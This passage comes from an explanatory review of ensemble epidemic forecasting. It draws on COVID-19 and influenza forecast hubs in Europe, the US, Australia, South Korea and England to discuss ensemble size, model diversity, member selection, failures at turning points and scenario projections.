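The table leaves out even numbers of models because the median of an even number of values is the average of the two middle ones. If two of four models are bad, the median averages a good value and a bad one. Becker and colleagues saw this effect in the European forecasts, where scores zigzagged between odd and even ensemble sizes when they used the median and changed more smoothly when they used the mean.

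Some of the narrowing is automatic because larger ensembles drawn from the same 21 models share more members, and at 21 only one ensemble is possible. If an ensemble's score were the average of its members' scores, going from four to seven models would narrow the spread by about 31%, but the actual reduction was nearly twice as large.

Becker and colleagues repeated the exercise for cases and deaths in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France, using 52 weeks of forecasts from March 2021 to March 2022. The typical score usually improved most between two and four models, then levelled off or improved more slowly. Forecasts of Polish deaths were among the exceptions, and kept improving beyond four models. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more models beat the baseline. The spread in scores also narrowed among small ensembles, some of which shared no models,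 so overlap cannot fully explain the narrowing here either.

This pattern fits the earlier formula for correlated errors, in which the first few models bring most of the gain.

Fox and colleagues recommend at least four validated models, and Becker and colleagues recommend about four to six. Both studies tested models from established hubs whose teams took part regularly. A new hub might need more, because some of its first models may be poor and some teams will miss deadlines. If each team submits 90% of the time, independently of the others, a hub with four teams receives all four forecasts in 66% of weeks, while a hub with six receives at least four in 98%.

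### Do mixed ensembles do better?

Becker and colleagues also tested whether the models should be of different types. They classified each model as mechanistic, statistical or semi-mechanistic, based on the teams' own descriptions. Mechanistic models represent transmission, statistical models extrapolate past data, and semi-mechanistic models add some transmission structure, such as an estimate of R, to a statistical model. Ensembles that mixed types had about the same range of scores as single-type ensembles and showed no clear advantage. Becker and colleagues also measured how far apart the members' forecasts were and found no clear relationship between that distance and the ensemble's score.

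They point out that this result contrasts with the error-ambiguity decomposition, but it doesn't contradict the algebra. If the sets that disagreed most also contained weaker models, their higher average error could have cancelled the benefit of disagreement.

Disagreement among models can also be a sign that the target is hard to predict. In the simulated epidemics of Béchade and colleagues, the relative spread of 14 models' forecasts correlated at 0.51 with the percentage error of their median. The error was small when the forecasts were close together, but could be small or large when they were far apart.

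Small samples are one reason to treat the result on mixed ensembles with caution. Becker and colleagues compared mixed and single-type ensembles only where there were at least ten of each. But ten single-type ensembles of three models can all come from the same five models, with each model appearing in six of them. A single unusually good or bad model could therefore hide a real advantage of mixing or create a false one.

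The labels may also be a poor guide to how models' errors differ. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, studied the UK Health Security Agency's forecasts of hospital admissions. All five of the agency's influenza models were statistical, but they behaved very differently. Around the peak, the model that did most harm to ensembles was one that fitted a smooth curve and extended it roughly exponentially. Exponential smoothing and a random walk, which gave flatter forecasts, helped most. Another model applied the typical growth rate for the same week in previous seasons. Over the whole season, the best three-model combinations contained this model and the random walk, which both had wide intervals, plus a third model with narrower ones. All of these combinations would count as single-type ensembles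 under the European labels.

Models of different types may also make similar errors because they use the same data. Dudley and Eisenberg sorted the US hub's case models into three groups by how closely their errors were correlated. The average correlation was 0.82 within groups and 0.60 across all pairs. If the groups were equally large, the average correlation between models from different groups would be about 0.49. By the earlier formula, combining one model from each group would leave about 66% of a single model's error variance, while combining any number of models from the same group would leave at least 82%.

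This suggests that the choice of models can matter a great deal, but the calculation is probably too favourable. Dudley and Eisenberg formed the groups from the errors themselves, so the correlations within them were bound to be high. They also calculated the correlations after the event, and warn that these can shift over time. Shared data would make mixing less useful, but would not remove the benefit if the models used those data differently. Small samples and crude labels seem more likely to explain why Becker and colleagues saw no advantage.

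Studies of individual models help to explain why the labels predict so little. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* (Sherratt, Grah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 181,851 forecasts from 47 models in the European hub, made between March 2021 and March 2023. Some types of model seemed more accurate than others, but the differences nearly disappeared once the analysis adjusted for the country, the state of the epidemic and the forecast horizon. There was weak evidence that models built for a single country did slightly better than those that covered several, which is consistent with the Polish and Slovenian results. Much of the variation between models remained unexplained.

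Different types of model can have similar average accuracy but do well at different times. In Béchade and colleagues' simulations, every autoregressive model ranked lower against the others at 14 days ahead than at seven, while every transmission model ranked higher. Rankings also depended on R. By WIS at 14 days, a vector autoregression that used past cases, mobility and hospitalisations had an average rank of 2.6 out of 14 when R was between 1.2 and 3, but 6.3 when R was between 0.5 and 0.8. An SEIR model that used mobility data was the best model when R was below 0.5, but seven models beat it when R was between 1.2 and 3.

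These differences are a good reason to include both types of model when nobody knows which phase is coming. But the simulations had perfect hospital data with no reporting delays, and the vector autoregression also received daily data on cases and mobility. The autoregression became less accurate when the extra data arrived less often, and Béchade and colleagues prefer the SEIR model with weekly or less frequent data.

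### Seven models in South Korea

Han, Apio and colleagues (2025), in *An ensemble approach improves the prediction of the COVID-19 pandemic*, combined an unusually broad mix of seven models: an SEIR model extended to cover deaths and waning immunity, four statistical models, including ARIMA and Holt-Winters, and two machine-learning models. They trained the models on South Korean data from January to mid-September 2022 and forecast daily cases, deaths and intensive-care patients for the next seven days.

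Han and colleagues combined the forecasts using a plain average, a weighted average and two stacking methods, in which a further model learns from the training period how to turn the component forecasts into a single one. For each of the three series, they noted the best and second-best methods on five measures of error. Ensembles took 18 of the 30 places on the raw data and 13 on data smoothed over seven days.

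Four of the 11 methods were ensembles, so by chance they would have taken about 11 of the 30 places. Their result on raw data looks good by that standard, but their result on smoothed data looks only slightly better than chance. The table gives each method's total absolute error as a share of the total count.

| Series | Best single model | Best ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, raw | 24.4% | 23.5% |
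| Deaths, raw | 17.2% | 11.8% |
| Intensive-care patients, raw | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Cases, smoothed | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Deaths, smoothed | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Intensive-care patients, smoothed | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Different single models were best for different series, and Han and colleagues argue from this that ensembles are more stable. But the 30 places all come from the same seven days in September 2022, and the five measures of error often agree because they use the same forecasts. A similar test on seven days of US data reversed the pattern, with ensembles taking 13 places on raw data and 21 on smoothed data. Han and colleagues did not build ensembles of a single type for comparison, so we cannot tell from their study whether the variety of models helped. Karami and colleagues' test of a mix of transmission, growth-curve and autoregressive models has the same limitation.

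### Choosing the members

Keeping only the models with the best scores over the previous four weeks brought no particular advantage in Europe. Becker and colleagues tested this with ensembles of three, five, eight or ten models, using weighted and unweighted means and medians. Selection made forecasts worse more often for deaths than for cases, and the clearest improvement was for cases in Poland. Some small ensembles beat the full one over the year, but Becker and colleagues found no way to identify them in advance.

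Fox and colleagues had more success when they ranked whole ensembles instead of individual models. They scored every combination of a given size on past data and tested the best one on later data. These ensembles beat randomly chosen ones of the same size 88% of the time, averaged across the hubs, compared with 63% for ensembles made from the models with the best individual scores. The four-model combination that scored best on past data performed about as well as the hub's published ensemble of all models. Careful selection can therefore let a small ensemble match a large one if the hub has a long enough record of the models forecasting together, but this comparison gives little reason to expect the small ensemble to do better.

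Individual scores are a poor basis for selection because a model's value depends on the errors of the others. Suppose that the average of n − 1 models misses an outcome by e. Adding another model with error x changes the average error to

$$\frac{(n-1)\,e + x}{n}.$$

If n − 1 models have an average error of e, where e is positive, adding a model with error x brings the average error closer to zero whenever x is between −(2n − 1)e and e. For example, if three models are too high by 10 on average, a fourth improves the average if it is too high by less than 10 or too low by less than 70.

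Kim and colleagues measured such contributions for ten models of US deaths over 109 weeks, combining forecasts by averaging their quantiles. The table shows six of the models. The third column gives the average improvement in WIS when a model joins ensembles of every possible size, with each size weighted equally. The last column gives the improvement when the model joins the other nine.

| Model | WIS alone | Improvement across all sizes | Improvement when added to the other nine |
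|---|---|---|---|
| BPagano-RtDriven | 40.2 | 2.81 | 0.71 |
| Karlen-pypm | 41.2 | 3.11 | 0.92 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 45.8 | 1.06 | −0.21 |
| USC-SIkJalpha | 51.7 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| Hub baseline | 52.1 | 0.10 | −0.62 |
| PSI-DRAFT | 71.7 | −1.94 | −1.00 |

As in Massachusetts, accurate models usually contributed most, but USC-SIkJalpha contributed more than MOBS-GLEAM_COVID despite being less accurate. Five of the ten models made the average of all ten slightly worse, although three of those five improved ensembles when their effects were averaged across all ensemble sizes. So a model that helps a small ensemble may add nothing to a large one. Kim and colleagues gave missing forecasts the worst score for that target, which penalised some models, but they found similar patterns with other ways of handling missing forecasts. Hubs can now calculate these contributions with *modelimportance* (2026),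 a software package that builds on this work.

One poor model can make a very small ensemble much less accurate. Kennedy and colleagues reran the English agency's six COVID-19 models for every week of the 2024–25 season, then scored all 20 possible ensembles of three. One experimental model projected the epidemic's growth rate forward and could give unusual forecasts when growth was close to zero. Around December, as pressure on hospitals approached its peak, the ensembles that contained this model scored up to 50% worse than the average of all 20. Any given model is in half of the 20 ensembles, so the ten without this one must have scored about 50% better than average. At worst, then, including the model made an ensemble's score about three times as bad.

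The same model was more useful than average near the end of the season, and over the whole season the differences between ensembles were usually small. The agency has nevertheless stopped using the model. Kennedy and colleagues combined forecasts with a mean, and a median would probably have limited the damage.

Kennedy and colleagues also argue that the largest possible ensemble is not always the best. The ensembles that the agency used during the season often contained more than three models. Their scores were 43% worse than the average of the three-model ensembles for COVID-19, but 47% better for influenza. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of ensemble size, because the agency had to work with unrevised data and models still in development, whereas the three-model ensembles used revised data and the models' final settings.

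Adding models doesn't guarantee that an ensemble will beat its best members. In *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts*, two individual models, COVID NearTerm and LEMMA, consistently outperformed the ensemble overall, although the rankings varied between counties.

A group of similar models can also outweigh the others in an ensemble. Ray and colleagues suggest grouping similar models and using one summary forecast for each group. The Australian consortium did something similar when a team submitted several versions of its model, dividing that team's weight among them. If one team submits three versions and two other teams submit one each, weighting every forecast equally would give the first team 60% of the total weight, while the Australian rule would give it a third.

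## Why do ensembles still fail when behaviour or policy changes abruptly?

Most component models assume that current conditions will continue. When a lockdown, a new variant or a change in testing breaks that assumption, their forecasts tend to miss in the same direction, so averaging them does not cancel the errors.

### Averages stay within the range of their members

Suppose again that the district has 1,000 new infections a day and a five-day infectious period. Three models assume that R will be 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, but the government imposes restrictions today and R drops at once to 0.8.

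| Days from now | Lowest forecast (R = 1.1) | Median forecast (R = 1.2) | Highest forecast (R = 1.3) | Actual infections per day (R = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,150 | 1,320 | 1,520 | 760 |
| 14 | 1,320 | 1,750 | 2,320 | 570 |
| 21 | 1,520 | 2,320 | 3,530 | 430 |
| 28 | 1,750 | 3,060 | 5,370 | 330 |

After four weeks, the actual multiplier is 0.33, while the models' multipliers run from 1.75 to 5.37. Their mean is 3.39 and their median 3.06, so both are roughly ten times too high. Reweighting the models can't fix this. For any weights that are positive and sum to one,

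$$\min_i x_i \;\le\; \sum_i w_i x_i \;\le\; \max_i x_i .$$

Even if the hub gave all the weight to the lowest forecast, the ensemble would still be more than five times too high. Negative weights could move the ensemble outside the range of the individual forecasts, but the hub would have to know in advance which way conditions were about to change.

The same limit applies to intervals. If an outcome falls below every model's 95% interval, it also falls below the ensemble's. The models' 0.025 quantiles are all above the outcome, so their mean and median are too. A linear pool, which averages the models' probabilities, also misses the outcome, because every model gives less than a 2.5% chance to a value that low, and so does their average.

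If even one model accounts for the restrictions, the result depends on how the forecasts are combined. With nine models at an R of 1.2 and one at 0.8, the median forecast is still 3,060 and the mean is about 2,790. But a linear pool puts a tenth of its probability near 330, so its 95% interval extends down to the actual outcome.

Close agreement between models can be particularly misleading. Suppose the three models had used R values of 1.18, 1.20 and 1.22. Their four-week forecasts would be 2,740, 3,060 and 3,430, with a standard deviation of about 280. If there is a one-in-four chance that restrictions will cut R from 1.2 to 0.8, uncertainty about policy alone has a standard deviation of about 1,190. The spread of the forecasts includes none of this uncertainty, because all three models assume that policy will stay the same.

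New data correct the models slowly. Suppose cases appear in the counts a week after infection, and each model fits a growth rate to the last 14 days of counts. One week after the restrictions begin, the data still show only growth. After two weeks, half the 14-day window shows growth and half shows decline, so the models forecast a flat line. After three weeks, the window finally contains only the decline. Weights based on past scores adapt even later, because the hub must wait another four weeks to score the first four-week forecasts of a decline.

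### Policy, behaviour, testing and the virus

Abrupt changes affect different parts of a transmission model. In an SIR model, R = βS/(γN), and the reporting rate ρ determines how many infections are reported as cases.

| Change | What it mainly alters | Earliest sign |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions | transmission rate β | the government's announcement |
| Voluntary behaviour | transmission rate β | mobility data and surveys |
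| Testing | reporting rate ρ | number of tests and share that are positive |
| New variant | β, and S if the variant evades immunity | genetic sequencing |

Restrictions usually have an announced start date, so a forecaster can sometimes allow for them before they take effect. How far people will comply is harder to predict. Voluntary changes in behaviour are unannounced and can happen without any change in the law. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, give the example of Sweden, where restaurant attendance fell sharply although the state had not enforced a lockdown.

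A change in testing can hide a rise in infections or create a false one. If infections grow by 75% in two weeks while the share reported falls from 40% to 23%, reported cases stay flat. A model fitted to those cases would estimate R at about 1. That estimate would be wrong, but the model could still forecast next week's reported cases accurately if the share reported keeps falling at the same rate.

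A variant that evades immunity can raise R even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose 80% of people are immune and a new variant infects half of them as easily as if they had no immunity. The susceptible share rises from 20% to 60%, so R triples.

These changes often coincide. Reported cases may grow more slowly because a lockdown is working, in which case hospital demand would fall, or because the testing system is overloaded, in which case demand would keep rising.

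### Turning points in Europe, Australia and the United States

The German and Polish hub ran into this problem within weeks of opening. On 19 October 2020, some models forecast that German cases would return to the lower levels of earlier weeks, while others forecast exponential growth. Bracher and colleagues report that several models had correctly identified the rising trend, but that a partial lockdown and new testing rules then probably flattened the curve. In the week ending 7 November, cases rose more slowly than almost every model had forecast, and the ensemble also overshot in early November. Over the whole study, its two-week-ahead 95% intervals for German cases contained seven of nine outcomes, and its 50% intervals contained three.

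At the time, nobody could be sure how much of the slowdown was real. On 18 November, Germany's public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, cautioned that counts for the week of 9–15 November were only partly comparable with earlier ones. In Poland, forecasts overshot just after cases peaked in mid-November, and the ensemble's one-week-ahead interval barely included the next count. Most models there had stopped overshooting a week later.

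EpiExpert, an average of predictions by people, was one of the entries that adapted quickly. The forecasters could take announced restrictions into account before the data showed any effect. Its WIS for German cases two weeks ahead was 11% better than the ensemble's. But its 95% intervals contained only three of nine outcomes, so the forecasters judged the direction better than their own uncertainty. Two models that ignored interventions, Epi1Ger and EpiNow2, also adjusted quickly to the flatter curve, so knowledge of policy was useful but not essential.

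Both Delta and Omicron arrived during the European hub's first year. Sherratt and colleagues found that forecasts did well while trends were stable but poorly around turning points, especially at longer horizons. The models varied widely in how well they allowed for a new variant, and the ensemble was very uncertain during those periods. This uncertainty is safer than false agreement between models, but it gives hospitals little guidance. The ensemble's relative WIS for cases averages stable and unstable weeks, so it doesn't show how much the variants reduced its accuracy.

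In Australia, the first Omicron wave (BA.1) arrived as most of the country was giving up strict suppression. The ensemble first forecast too few cases and then too many, and its intervals were too narrow. It also consistently predicted that cases would peak about two weeks later than they did. Moss and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the transmission models, which did not allow for the large loss of vaccine protection against Omicron, rapid changes in the share of infections detected, or reduced contact during the school holidays. Relaxing the assumptions about immunity and detection did not correct the predicted timing of the peak.

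Even so, the government could see from the forecasts that cases would start to fall within weeks, which was useful when infections among workers were disrupting food supplies. Across the Australian waves, forecasts made two to four weeks before a peak were more often too low than too high, while those made within a week of it tended to be too high. Because the error changes direction near the peak, a correction based on recent errors could make the forecasts worse.

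The largest body of evidence comes from the United States. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases for the country, its states and its counties. It used estimates of R to divide each state's epidemic into periods of growth, peaks, decline and low points. Accuracy was generally worst during growth, followed by decline. As cases grew in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% prediction intervals contained fewer than half of the observed case counts. In November 2020, this was true even of the ensemble's one-week-ahead state forecasts.

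The ensemble often predicted the right direction during these surges but not the speed. Confident forecasts of a rise were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks. In December 2021, as Omicron spread, reported cases were outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most places at every forecast horizon. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts that month.

The ensemble was still a better choice than most of its members. It outscored the baseline in all four phases, while only seven of 22 teams' forecasts beat the baseline for the states over the whole period. One entry, LNQ-ens1, outperformed the ensemble on nearly every measure, and its 95% intervals covered at least 90% of observed values at every geographic scale. LNQ-ens1 was also an ensemble, combining three machine-learning models with weights that its team chose by hand each week. But it stopped in June 2021, before the Delta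 and Omicron surges, so it avoided two of the three most difficult periods.

*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* likewise found that about two-thirds of the case models failed to beat a forecast of no change, and a third also did worse than a simple linear trend. Unlike Lopez and colleagues, it found that no type of model, including ensembles, was superior. The findings may differ because this paper measured percentage errors of central forecasts, whereas the WIS also rewards realistic uncertainty.

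### Why case forecasts become more overconfident further ahead

An interval that is wide enough one week ahead can be far too narrow at four weeks if the model assumes that growth will stay constant. Suppose that the weekly growth rate takes a random step each week as behaviour, policy and the virus change. The steps are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of s. A step in the first week affects growth in all h weeks of the forecast, a step in the second week affects h − 1 of them, and so on. The logarithm of the count h weeks ahead therefore has the variance

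$$s^2\,(1^2+2^2+\dots+h^2) = s^2\,\frac{h(h+1)(2h+1)}{6}.$$

The standard deviation rises from s at one week to 5.5s at four weeks. The table shows what happens to 95% intervals that have the correct width at one week but then widen too slowly. A random walk typically produces intervals that widen with the square root of the horizon, while a model that treats the current growth rate as uncertain but constant typically produces intervals that widen in proportion to the horizon.

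| Weeks ahead | Actual standard deviation | Coverage if width grows with √h | Coverage if width grows with h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0s | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 2.2s | 79% | 92% |
| 3 | 3.7s | 64% | 88% |
| 4 | 5.5s | 53% | 85% |

Real forecasts, including the German and Polish ensemble's forecasts of cases, show declines of similar size. For influenza admissions in the United States, *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that coverage of the ensemble's 95% prediction intervals fell from 90% one week ahead to 84% four weeks ahead in the first season, and from 86% to 78% in the second. The paper gives a lack of comparable past data as another possible cause.

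Uncertainty about growth also makes very large outcomes more likely than a symmetrical interval suggests. Taleb and colleagues point out that if the growth rate r follows an exponential distribution, the size of the epidemic follows a power law. If the growth rate exceeds any value a with probability e^(−λa), the chance that infections multiply by more than x over h days is

$$P(e^{rh} > x) = P\!\left(r > \frac{\ln x}{h}\right) = x^{-\lambda/h}.$$

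With an average growth rate of 4% a day, λ is 25. The chance of more than a tenfold rise is then about 0.03% after one week but 13% after four. From 25 days onwards, the mean of the distribution is infinite. This calculation shows why the mean of a long-range forecast can depend almost entirely on a few extreme possibilities. It can't serve as a forecast itself, because a real epidemic runs out of people to infect and this distribution ignores the possibility of decline.

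### When a forecast changes the outcome

A published forecast can change the behaviour it assumes. If people read that hospitals will soon be full, they may stay at home, and officials may tighten restrictions. Those responses then make the forecast too high.

Suppose that R in the district would be 1.2 if nobody published a forecast, and that infections would then reach 3,060 a day in four weeks. Suppose also that people become more cautious when a forecast is published, lowering R by 0.05 for every 1,000 daily infections in the forecast.

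| Published forecast for day 28 | R that follows | Actual infections per day on day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,060 | 1.05 | 1,300 |
| 1,830 | 1.11 | 1,830 |
| 1,300 | 1.14 | 2,130 |

Only a forecast of 1,830 infections comes true. A forecast of 3,060 is much too high, but it leads to 1,300 infections, fewer than the accurate forecast does. Publishing a forecast of 1,300 would reassure people and lead to 2,130 infections. The forecast that does most to limit the epidemic therefore scores worse than the accurate one.

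Taleb and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge a forecast by its later accuracy if the forecast itself changed the outcome. They suggest reading some forecasts as warnings, such as the June 2020 statement by Anthony Fauci, a leading US health official, that infections could reach 100,000 a day. Similarly, Moss and colleagues think the greatest value of forecasts in Australia during the Delta wave may have been in showing how quickly cases could rise if transmission went unchecked.

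Neither paper measures how much forecasts changed behaviour, and one could excuse almost any forecast that was too high by saying that people reacted to it. This explanation is weakest for short-term forecasts of deaths, because staying at home today can't prevent a death tomorrow from an infection caught weeks ago. People do have time to react to a forecast of cases three or four weeks ahead, so if that forecast is too high, it is hard to tell whether the model was poor or the warning worked.

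### The argument that COVID-19 forecasting failed

In June 2020, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that epidemic forecasting had a poor record even before the pandemic and had largely failed during it.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| New York might need up to 140,000 hospital beds | 18,569 people in hospital on 10 April 2020 |
| Over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening | 896 deaths |
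| 3,100 to 65,000 deaths from swine flu in the United Kingdom | 457 deaths |

They also found large errors in forecasts of the next day's deaths. In a version of the paper dated 11 June, Ioannidis and colleagues compared eight US hub models' forecasts of deaths in a single week, about three weeks ahead. The central forecasts ranged from 2,419 to 11,190 deaths, and the 95% intervals ran from fewer than 100 to more than 16,000.

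Ioannidis and colleagues blame forecasting failures on poor early data, the assumption that everyone mixes evenly, undisclosed methods and several other faults. They think the sensitivity of exponential models to small errors cannot be fixed. They also blame groupthink, which directly affects ensembles. If modellers adjust their assumptions to match the prevailing view, their forecasts become more alike, and the ensemble looks more certain without becoming more accurate.

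The paper was partly a response to an essay by Nassim Taleb, who replied with colleagues that both the forecasters and their critics were wrong to focus on single numbers. They argue that a few extreme outcomes matter so much in a pandemic that a central forecast is a poor basis for decisions even when it proves correct. Ioannidis and colleagues had called this criticism of single-number forecasts a straw man, because serious modellers use full probability distributions. Andrew Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, agreed with Taleb that point forecasts are close to useless, but added that forecasting whole distributions is "really hard".

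Taleb and Ioannidis also disagreed about how to use the historical record. Cirillo and Taleb had studied 72 major epidemics and concluded that the distribution of deaths has an extremely heavy tail. Ioannidis and colleagues objected that historical records include the worst outbreaks but omit countless small ones. Taleb and colleagues answered that their analysis covered only pandemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that repeatedly drawing 30 of the 72 at random gave similar results. This supports the estimate of the tail but does little to help predict whether a particular outbreak will be severe, which hospitals need to know.

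The dispute matters most for deciding what counts as a failure. New York's high projection was made when infections were doubling nearly every three days. People then changed their behaviour, so the gap between projection and outcome combines the model's error with the effect of that change. Ioannidis and colleagues warn against crediting lockdowns with the whole gap. Georgia is a stronger example for them because the state was relaxing restrictions, so no new lockdown could explain the low number of deaths. Continued voluntary caution might explain part of it, but a model that assumes contact returns to normal after reopening is still wrong about behaviour.

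Most of the examples Ioannidis and colleagues give are projections from single models, some of them for months ahead, so they are weak evidence about ensembles. The wide range of forecasts from the eight hub models is a reason to distrust any one of them, which is also the usual argument for combining them. Later results from the hubs support part of the criticism. Case forecasts were unreliable in the weeks when people most needed them, but the US ensemble's forecasts of deaths clearly beat the baseline. Ioannidis and colleagues recommended forecasting full distributions and continually checking models against outcomes, rather than abandoning forecasting. Forecast hubs do both.

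### Stating the assumptions in advance

One remedy is to forecast what would happen under each of several policies. If s is a scenario, the full forecast for an outcome Y is

$$P(Y) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(Y\mid s).$$

In an ordinary ensemble, the scenario is implicit in the members' assumptions. A scenario ensemble gives a separate forecast, P(Y | s), for each scenario s and leaves the user to judge how likely each scenario is, P(s). In the example district, it would forecast about 3,060 infections a day if restrictions stay the same and about 330 if new restrictions cut R to 0.8. An official deciding whether to impose the new restrictions needs to compare these two forecasts, and an average of them would not help.

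The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has collected scenario projections from several teams since December 2020. *Evaluation of the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* assesses projections for up to six months ahead, covering February 2021 to November 2022. It considers how plausible the scenarios were and how well calibrated the models were.

It needs to consider both because a projection can miss for either reason. Suppose that a model projects 3,060 infections a day with R at 1.2, but restrictions cut R to 0.8 and the outcome is 326. Rerun with the actual restrictions, the model would have projected 400. The total error then splits into two factors:

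$$\frac{3{,}060}{326} = \frac{3{,}060}{400}\times\frac{400}{326} \approx 7.7\times 1.2 .$$

The wrong scenario accounts for a factor of 7.7 and the model for only 1.2. Without such a rerun, an evaluator can judge the model only on periods when the scenario stayed close to reality.

In *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions*, Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) measured how much the policy assumption mattered for a single model. To help choose sites for a vaccine trial, they used Covasim, which simulates individual people, in mid-2020 to project cases in 72 cities and regions from 15 September to 31 October. For most places, they ran one scenario with no change in restrictions and four in which transmission rose by 10% or 20%, starting six or ten weeks after the data ended. The lowest and highest of the five median projections formed the predicted range.

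The actual number of diagnosed cases fell within the projected range in 27 of the 72 places. In 78% of the others, the projections were too low. For Paris, the model projected that between 0.41% and 0.52% of the population would test positive in 30 days, but the actual figure was 3.7%.

| Policy assumption | Places | Outcome within the range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct to within a month | 51 | 25 (49%) |
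| Incorrect | 21 | 2 (10%) |

Of 17 possible explanations, only a correct policy assumption remained statistically significant after adjustment. It raised the odds of an accurate projection about 15-fold, although the 95% interval runs from 2 to 209. Even with the right policy assumption, half of the projections missed. This may be partly because the range came only from medians and left out the randomness within each scenario.

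Scenarios can therefore prevent one kind of confusion, but they don't predict which scenario will occur. They also fail when something happens that no scenario includes, such as the arrival of an unexpected variant. Combining projections within a scenario still doesn't correct an error that every team makes, such as overestimating how well a lockdown works.

### England's projections with no change in policy

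England's medium-term projections were in effect an ensemble with a single scenario. Modelling groups projected hospital admissions, occupied beds and deaths four to six weeks ahead, assuming that nothing would change except population immunity, expected vaccinations and known events such as school terms. Manley, Bayley and colleagues (2024), in *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections*, stress that the aim was to show where current policy was leading, not to predict what the government would do.

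The evaluation covered projections from November 2021 to December 2022, when England had almost no legal restrictions. The assumption about policy was therefore nearly correct, but Omicron subvariants kept arriving and people remained free to change their behaviour. This makes the period a useful test of how the ensemble performed when things other than policy changed.

For hospital admissions, only one model had a better median relative WIS than the combined projection, whose worst score was better than any model's worst. The combined projection's 50% and 90% intervals also had the best coverage overall. But its performance was still worst around turning points. All the models tended to project too many admissions, especially near peaks, so combining them could not remove the bias.

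The least accurate admissions projections of the whole period were published in early January 2022, a few days after average daily admissions peaked at 2,040 on 1 January, up from 643 in late November. The groups had already recognised that the situation was unusually uncertain, so they limited the admissions projection to two weeks and published no combined projection for beds or deaths. A shorter horizon keeps the most unreliable numbers out of use, although it doesn't improve the model.

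Structural differences between the models gave the ensemble some protection against changes that at least one model represented. The University of Manchester's model changed its transmission rate only when the modeller added a change point, so it could keep projecting a decline while immunity was wearing off. Models that included waning immunity had a better chance of predicting the next rise. But none of the models reproduced the regular rise and fall of Omicron waves, which peaked roughly every ten weeks.

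### Earlier signals

Data on behaviour can help forecasts respond to a change sooner. In the example district, mobility data might show within days that people had stopped travelling, while case counts took two to three weeks to produce a correct trend. The modeller still has to estimate how much the drop in travel reduces transmission, and that relationship may shift if people start wearing masks or meeting outdoors. Mobility data also describe only what people have already done, so a four-week forecast still needs an assumption about how they will behave over those four weeks.

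Lopez and colleagues cite research in which data from internet searches, medical claims and online surveys slightly improved the accuracy of case forecasts, while wastewater data gave mixed results. Of the 26 models in their evaluation, seven used mobility data and three assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. Only one of those three, CU-select, beat the baseline for both the country and the states. Three models are too few to show whether such assumptions help, since the models also differed in many other ways.

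Signals that identify a specific cause can be more useful. In Australia, genetic data on BA.5 turned the forecasts upwards before total cases started to rise. Surveys of how many people with symptoms sought a test probably helped the Australian models in later Omicron waves, when the ensemble's coverage improved markedly. Cases also grew and fell more slowly in those waves, which may explain some of the improvement.

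People can use information that no model has as an input. In the 2022–23 influenza season in the United States, only one entry, which relied on human judgement, had 95% intervals that covered more than 80% of the observed values while admissions were rising quickly and then peaking. That entry submitted too few forecasts for the full-season evaluation. Human judgement also doesn't guarantee realistic uncertainty, since EpiExpert's intervals had poor coverage in Germany.

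### Wider intervals and simulated outbreaks

Widening the intervals is the simplest way to reduce overconfidence. Suppose the district's forecaster is choosing between a 95% interval of 1,750 to 5,370 infections a day and one of 330 to 5,370. The wider interval adds 1,420 to the interval score every time. If restrictions bring infections down to 330, the penalty on the narrow interval is 40 × 1,420, or 56,800. The wider interval therefore has the better expected score if the chance of such restrictions is above 2.5%.

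When behaviour or policy might change abruptly, an honest forecaster would often have to give a wider interval, but a hospital could not use it to decide whether to open or close wards. The US baseline has this problem. It always predicts no change, yet Lopez and colleagues found that it beat most teams' forecasts while cases were rising or falling, because its intervals were wider. A hub can also widen its ensemble's intervals based on past errors. This can correct average coverage, but errors from calm months will understate the uncertainty just before a lockdown or a new variant.

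Training models on simulated outbreaks could give them examples that the historical record lacks. A simulator can produce thousands of epidemics with lockdowns, new variants and changes in testing at different times. A statistical model trained on them could learn how often growth stops suddenly and how quickly infections then fall. It might detect a turning point sooner than a model trained on only two or three real waves, and the simulated examples would justify wider prediction intervals beforehand.

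But the model would also learn the simulator's assumptions. If lockdowns occur in a tenth of simulated outbreaks but half of real ones, the model will underestimate the chance of a sudden fall. If every model in an ensemble learns from the same simulator, they will all share that error. More simulations would describe the range of possible responses in greater detail, but they contain no information about what a particular government will decide next week.
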